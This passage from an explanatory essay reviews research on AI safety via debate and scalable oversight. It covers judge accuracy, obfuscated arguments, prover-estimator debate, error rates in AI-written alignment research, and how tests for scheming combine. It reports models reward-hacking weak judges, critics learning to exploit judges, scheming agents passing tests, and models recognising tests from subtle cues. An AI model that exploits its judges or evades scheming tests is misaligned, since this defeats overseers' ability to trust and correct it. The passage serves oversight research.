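| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 study, when people started with the right answer and a single adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49% of their final answers were right. Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points among both mainstream and sceptical participants.

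Despite the improvement, judges still made many mistakes. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised people's accuracy from below the 50% expected from guessing to a little above it. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, also found that changes in how one side argued moved people's verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right.

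Debate was less dependable when the judge was a language model, as it would have to be on most rungs of the ladder. When Carro and colleagues gave the judges no beliefs in advance, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but cut that of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72% to 48%. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed solutions to programming and logic problems and another criticised them. The critic helped the judge in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarising them. Further rebuttals after the first critique made no measurable difference.

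Debate may also make it harder for a model to exploit a weak judge during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training a model on mathematics with a weaker model as judge. The model quickly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes when it was trained alone, but the judge stayed accurate throughout when a critic took part. But the training needs careful balancing, because the critic can also learn to exploit the judge.

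### Why these results may not carry over

In all these experiments, the researchers could measure accuracy because they knew the right answers, which they hid from the judges. Nobody can run the same test on a question like free will, which has no agreed answer. There are also reasons to expect debate to work less well on conceptual questions.

Debate may help mainly by giving the judge missing facts. In the COVID-19 study, for example, the debaters could cite scientific sources. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that a judge who lacks information is a poor stand-in for one who lacks ability, because a judge with all the facts can still be misled by reasoning that is too sophisticated. In philosophy, the judge often already has every relevant fact but struggles to decide how much each consideration counts.

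When Jiang and colleagues tested debate on expert-level questions, judges less capable than the debaters were right 49.2% of the time. Accuracy rose to 62.1% when the two models instead worked together to find the point their disagreement depended on, and were free to change their positions. But this method assumes that both models are honestly trying to find the truth, which an evaluator may need to check.

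Debate also depends on false positions being harder to defend than true ones. Someone who gives a false date for an event will sooner or later contradict the records. But in philosophy, a debater can often concede an objection and keep their position, as Argle does when he accepts that his theory of holes conflicts with common sense. The verdict then depends on how serious the judge thinks the objection is, and a skilled debater may be able to make it seem minor.

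*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that, on subjective questions, models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their prior beliefs. This is reassuring only if those beliefs are true, which nobody can check on such questions. The judges were also language models, and their own prior beliefs affected the results.

Breaking a question into smaller ones doesn't remove the need for judgement either. Bowkis and colleagues point out that experts may still disagree about some of them, such as how relevant a particular experiment is. Breaking up the question is still useful if people judge each part more reliably than the whole. How often this is true of AI safety research is an open question.

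### Flaws that neither side can find

A debater can also win by making an argument too long to check. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. A dishonest debater could often support a false conclusion with an argument that both sides knew must contain a mistake, but neither could find it. Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*.

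They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Mathematicians know that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it has no prime factors. At least one of these claims must be false, but the opponent can't say which without learning something about the factors that nobody knows.

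An honest debater with a long, correct argument can face the same accusation. The opponent says there must be a flaw somewhere but admits to not knowing where. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. The judge will usually see 20 sound steps whether the argument is honest or not. In the RSA-2048 example, a judge could learn that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it, and so trust the honest side. Barnes and Christiano found no similar way to tell which side was honest in the arguments about physics.

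They trace the problem partly to the way experts know things. Long experience may make an expert rightly confident in an answer without enabling them to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Philosophy has similar cases. Zeno argued that Achilles can never overtake a tortoise that has a head start, because whenever he reaches the place where it was, it has moved on. Anyone who watches such a race can see that the conclusion is false, but people have argued for more than two thousand years about where the reasoning fails. Observation can't settle a surprising conclusion about ethics or consciousness in this way, so a judge may be unable to tell whether a model has made a discovery or hidden a mistake.

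*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving et al., 2025) offers a partial solution. One model, the prover, breaks an argument into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. The prover must then challenge one of these probabilities as too high or too low and defend the challenge. If the argument contains a flaw that neither model can find, the estimator can give many of the claims fairly low probabilities, and the prover can't reliably show that any particular probability is wrong, so the argument fails even though the flaw hasn't been found.

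Some correct arguments also fail under this method. Suppose a conclusion follows only if 100 separate claims are all true, and they are. If the estimator gives each claim a 99% chance and treats them as independent, the conclusion's probability falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The prover would then have to convince a judge that 99% is too low, which is a very fine distinction for a human to make. The method can guarantee success only for stable arguments, in which small changes in the claims' probabilities do not have a large effect on the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people should be suspicious of unstable arguments anyway. An earlier version of their paper defined stability in a way that introduced a mistake into its main theorem, which three of them later found and corrected.

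The mathematics also assumes that people judge the simplest claims correctly. If people systematically misjudge one of those claims, for example because they share a mistaken moral intuition, the debate can give the wrong answer even if both models follow the rules.

### Errors that reviewers are likely to miss

Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI-written research on alignment could contain more undetected errors than human research, even if no system is trying to sabotage it. Their main concern is training on human approval. Suppose a model's research contains 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They find 82 errors and miss 18. If training the model to avoid what reviewers object to removes nine-tenths of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, reviewers then find about 9 errors and miss about 10. The research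 has improved, but the number of errors missed has fallen by less than half, while the number found has fallen by almost 90%. Most of the remaining errors are subtle. If training also teaches the model new ways of looking right, the number of missed errors could even rise.

Models may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and puts "scheming" in the file name, where the model under test can see it. A reviewer who noticed this could easily fix it, but might never check for it because a human researcher would be unlikely to make that mistake. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so they could recognise a test from details that no reviewer would check.

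AI agents can produce far more research than people can read carefully, and reviewers under pressure to keep up will miss more mistakes. Future systems may also rely on concepts or patterns that people can't follow, and then reviewers could not find the mistakes however much time they had.

Even if every paper is sound, people can make mistakes when they combine the results. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that a new agent is scheming, and researchers have ten papers that each report a test that found no sign of scheming. A safe agent would pass every test, and a scheming agent has a 20% chance of passing any one of them.

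If the tests are independent, a scheming agent has a 0.2¹⁰ chance of passing all ten, or about one in ten million. But suppose all ten papers rely on one assumption about how such agents behave, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false. A scheming agent passes every test if the assumption is false, and otherwise has an independent one in nine chance of passing each test. The chance of passing any single test is still 20%, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2.

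| | Independent tests | Tests with a shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a scheming agent passes one test | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that it passes all ten | About 1 in 10 million | About 10% |
| Chance that the agent is scheming after one pass | 17% | 17% |
| Chance that it is scheming after ten passes | About 1 in 10 million | About 9% |

A reviewer who examined the papers one at a time would see no difference between the two cases. If the papers share the assumption, adding 100 more of the same kind would still leave the risk at about 9%.

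Human researchers share assumptions, but copies of one model also share their training and many of their habits, so adding more judges may do little to reduce their errors. When Carro and colleagues used panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, seven judges were no more accurate than three. In the panels of seven, judges in the minority gave up a right answer during discussion 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time. The judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, which may explain part of the difference.

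Existing debate methods don't solve this problem either, according to Bowkis and colleagues. Debate typically treats a claim as following logically from smaller claims, so combining them is easy once the judge has settled each one. But a safety assessment has to combine uncertain findings whose errors may be connected in ways nobody has noticed.

### Whether human judgement is a good enough start

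Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI and philosophy, doubts that people can supervise philosophical work. His post *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* compares AI's attempts at philosophy with early image generators' drawings of hands, which often had too many fingers. Anyone could see that the hands were wrong, and developers could collect more photographs. But good philosophy is scarce, nobody can quickly produce more of it, and it is hard to tell whether a model has improved at it.

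Dai worries that AI systems will become so persuasive that people can't defend themselves against bad philosophical arguments. One reader replied that people would notice if AI systems were bad at philosophy and wouldn't hand power to them, just as nobody would employ a system as a mathematician if it was bad at mathematics. That reply is reasonable for models whose reasoning is obviously bad, but obfuscated arguments and training on approval both produce mistakes that look like good work.

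In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Dai adds that human feedback is slow and expensive, and has no ultimately trustworthy basis. Relying on human evaluations also seems unsafe to Dai once a superhuman system is optimising for them. Dai finds the results of techniques such as debate underwhelming so far, and worries that a model might seem philosophically competent while lacking important parts of human philosophy. By the time people discovered this, AI systems might be ahead of them in most other areas, and it could be too late to stop.

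Dai's most basic objection is that much of human philosophy, including its methods, must be wrong, because people disagree about it so much. Even perfect graders higher up the ladder would therefore be improving on standards from the bottom rung that may have been mistaken. Developers would also have to choose between imposing their own philosophical tradition on everyone else, having AI systems somehow reproduce the whole range of human traditions, and finding a compromise. Dai finds none of these options attractive.

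Disagreement about conclusions doesn't by itself show that people's standards for arguments are wrong. A utilitarian and a Kantian, who can't both be right about ethics, can still both see that the first critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument fails. The agreement among LMCA's small group of raters gives this reply limited support.

Carlsmith is more hopeful, partly because he sees many ways to make progress without solving philosophy first. Developers can collect good examples of people applying a principle to a new case in practice, as well as arguments from academic papers. They can have the best human philosophers evaluate reasoning that no human could have produced. They can also let models reflect on their own principles in a contained setting and observe where this leads. Tools for examining a model's internal activity might show whether it reasons in a way people trust, even when people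 can't assess its conclusion. AI systems could help with all this research.

He also thinks many philosophical mistakes are survivable, since people make them all the time. The most dangerous things an AI system could do, such as killing people or lying about its motives, are easy to recognise as wrong. Developers could therefore first build systems that reliably avoid such actions, then use those systems to work on subtler questions.

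Carlsmith sees manipulation as a possible exception to this order of work. Systems capable enough to help with the research may already be able to manipulate the researchers, and recognising manipulation may require subtle philosophy. The researchers would then need a good answer to one of the hard questions before they could safely rely on AI help with the others.
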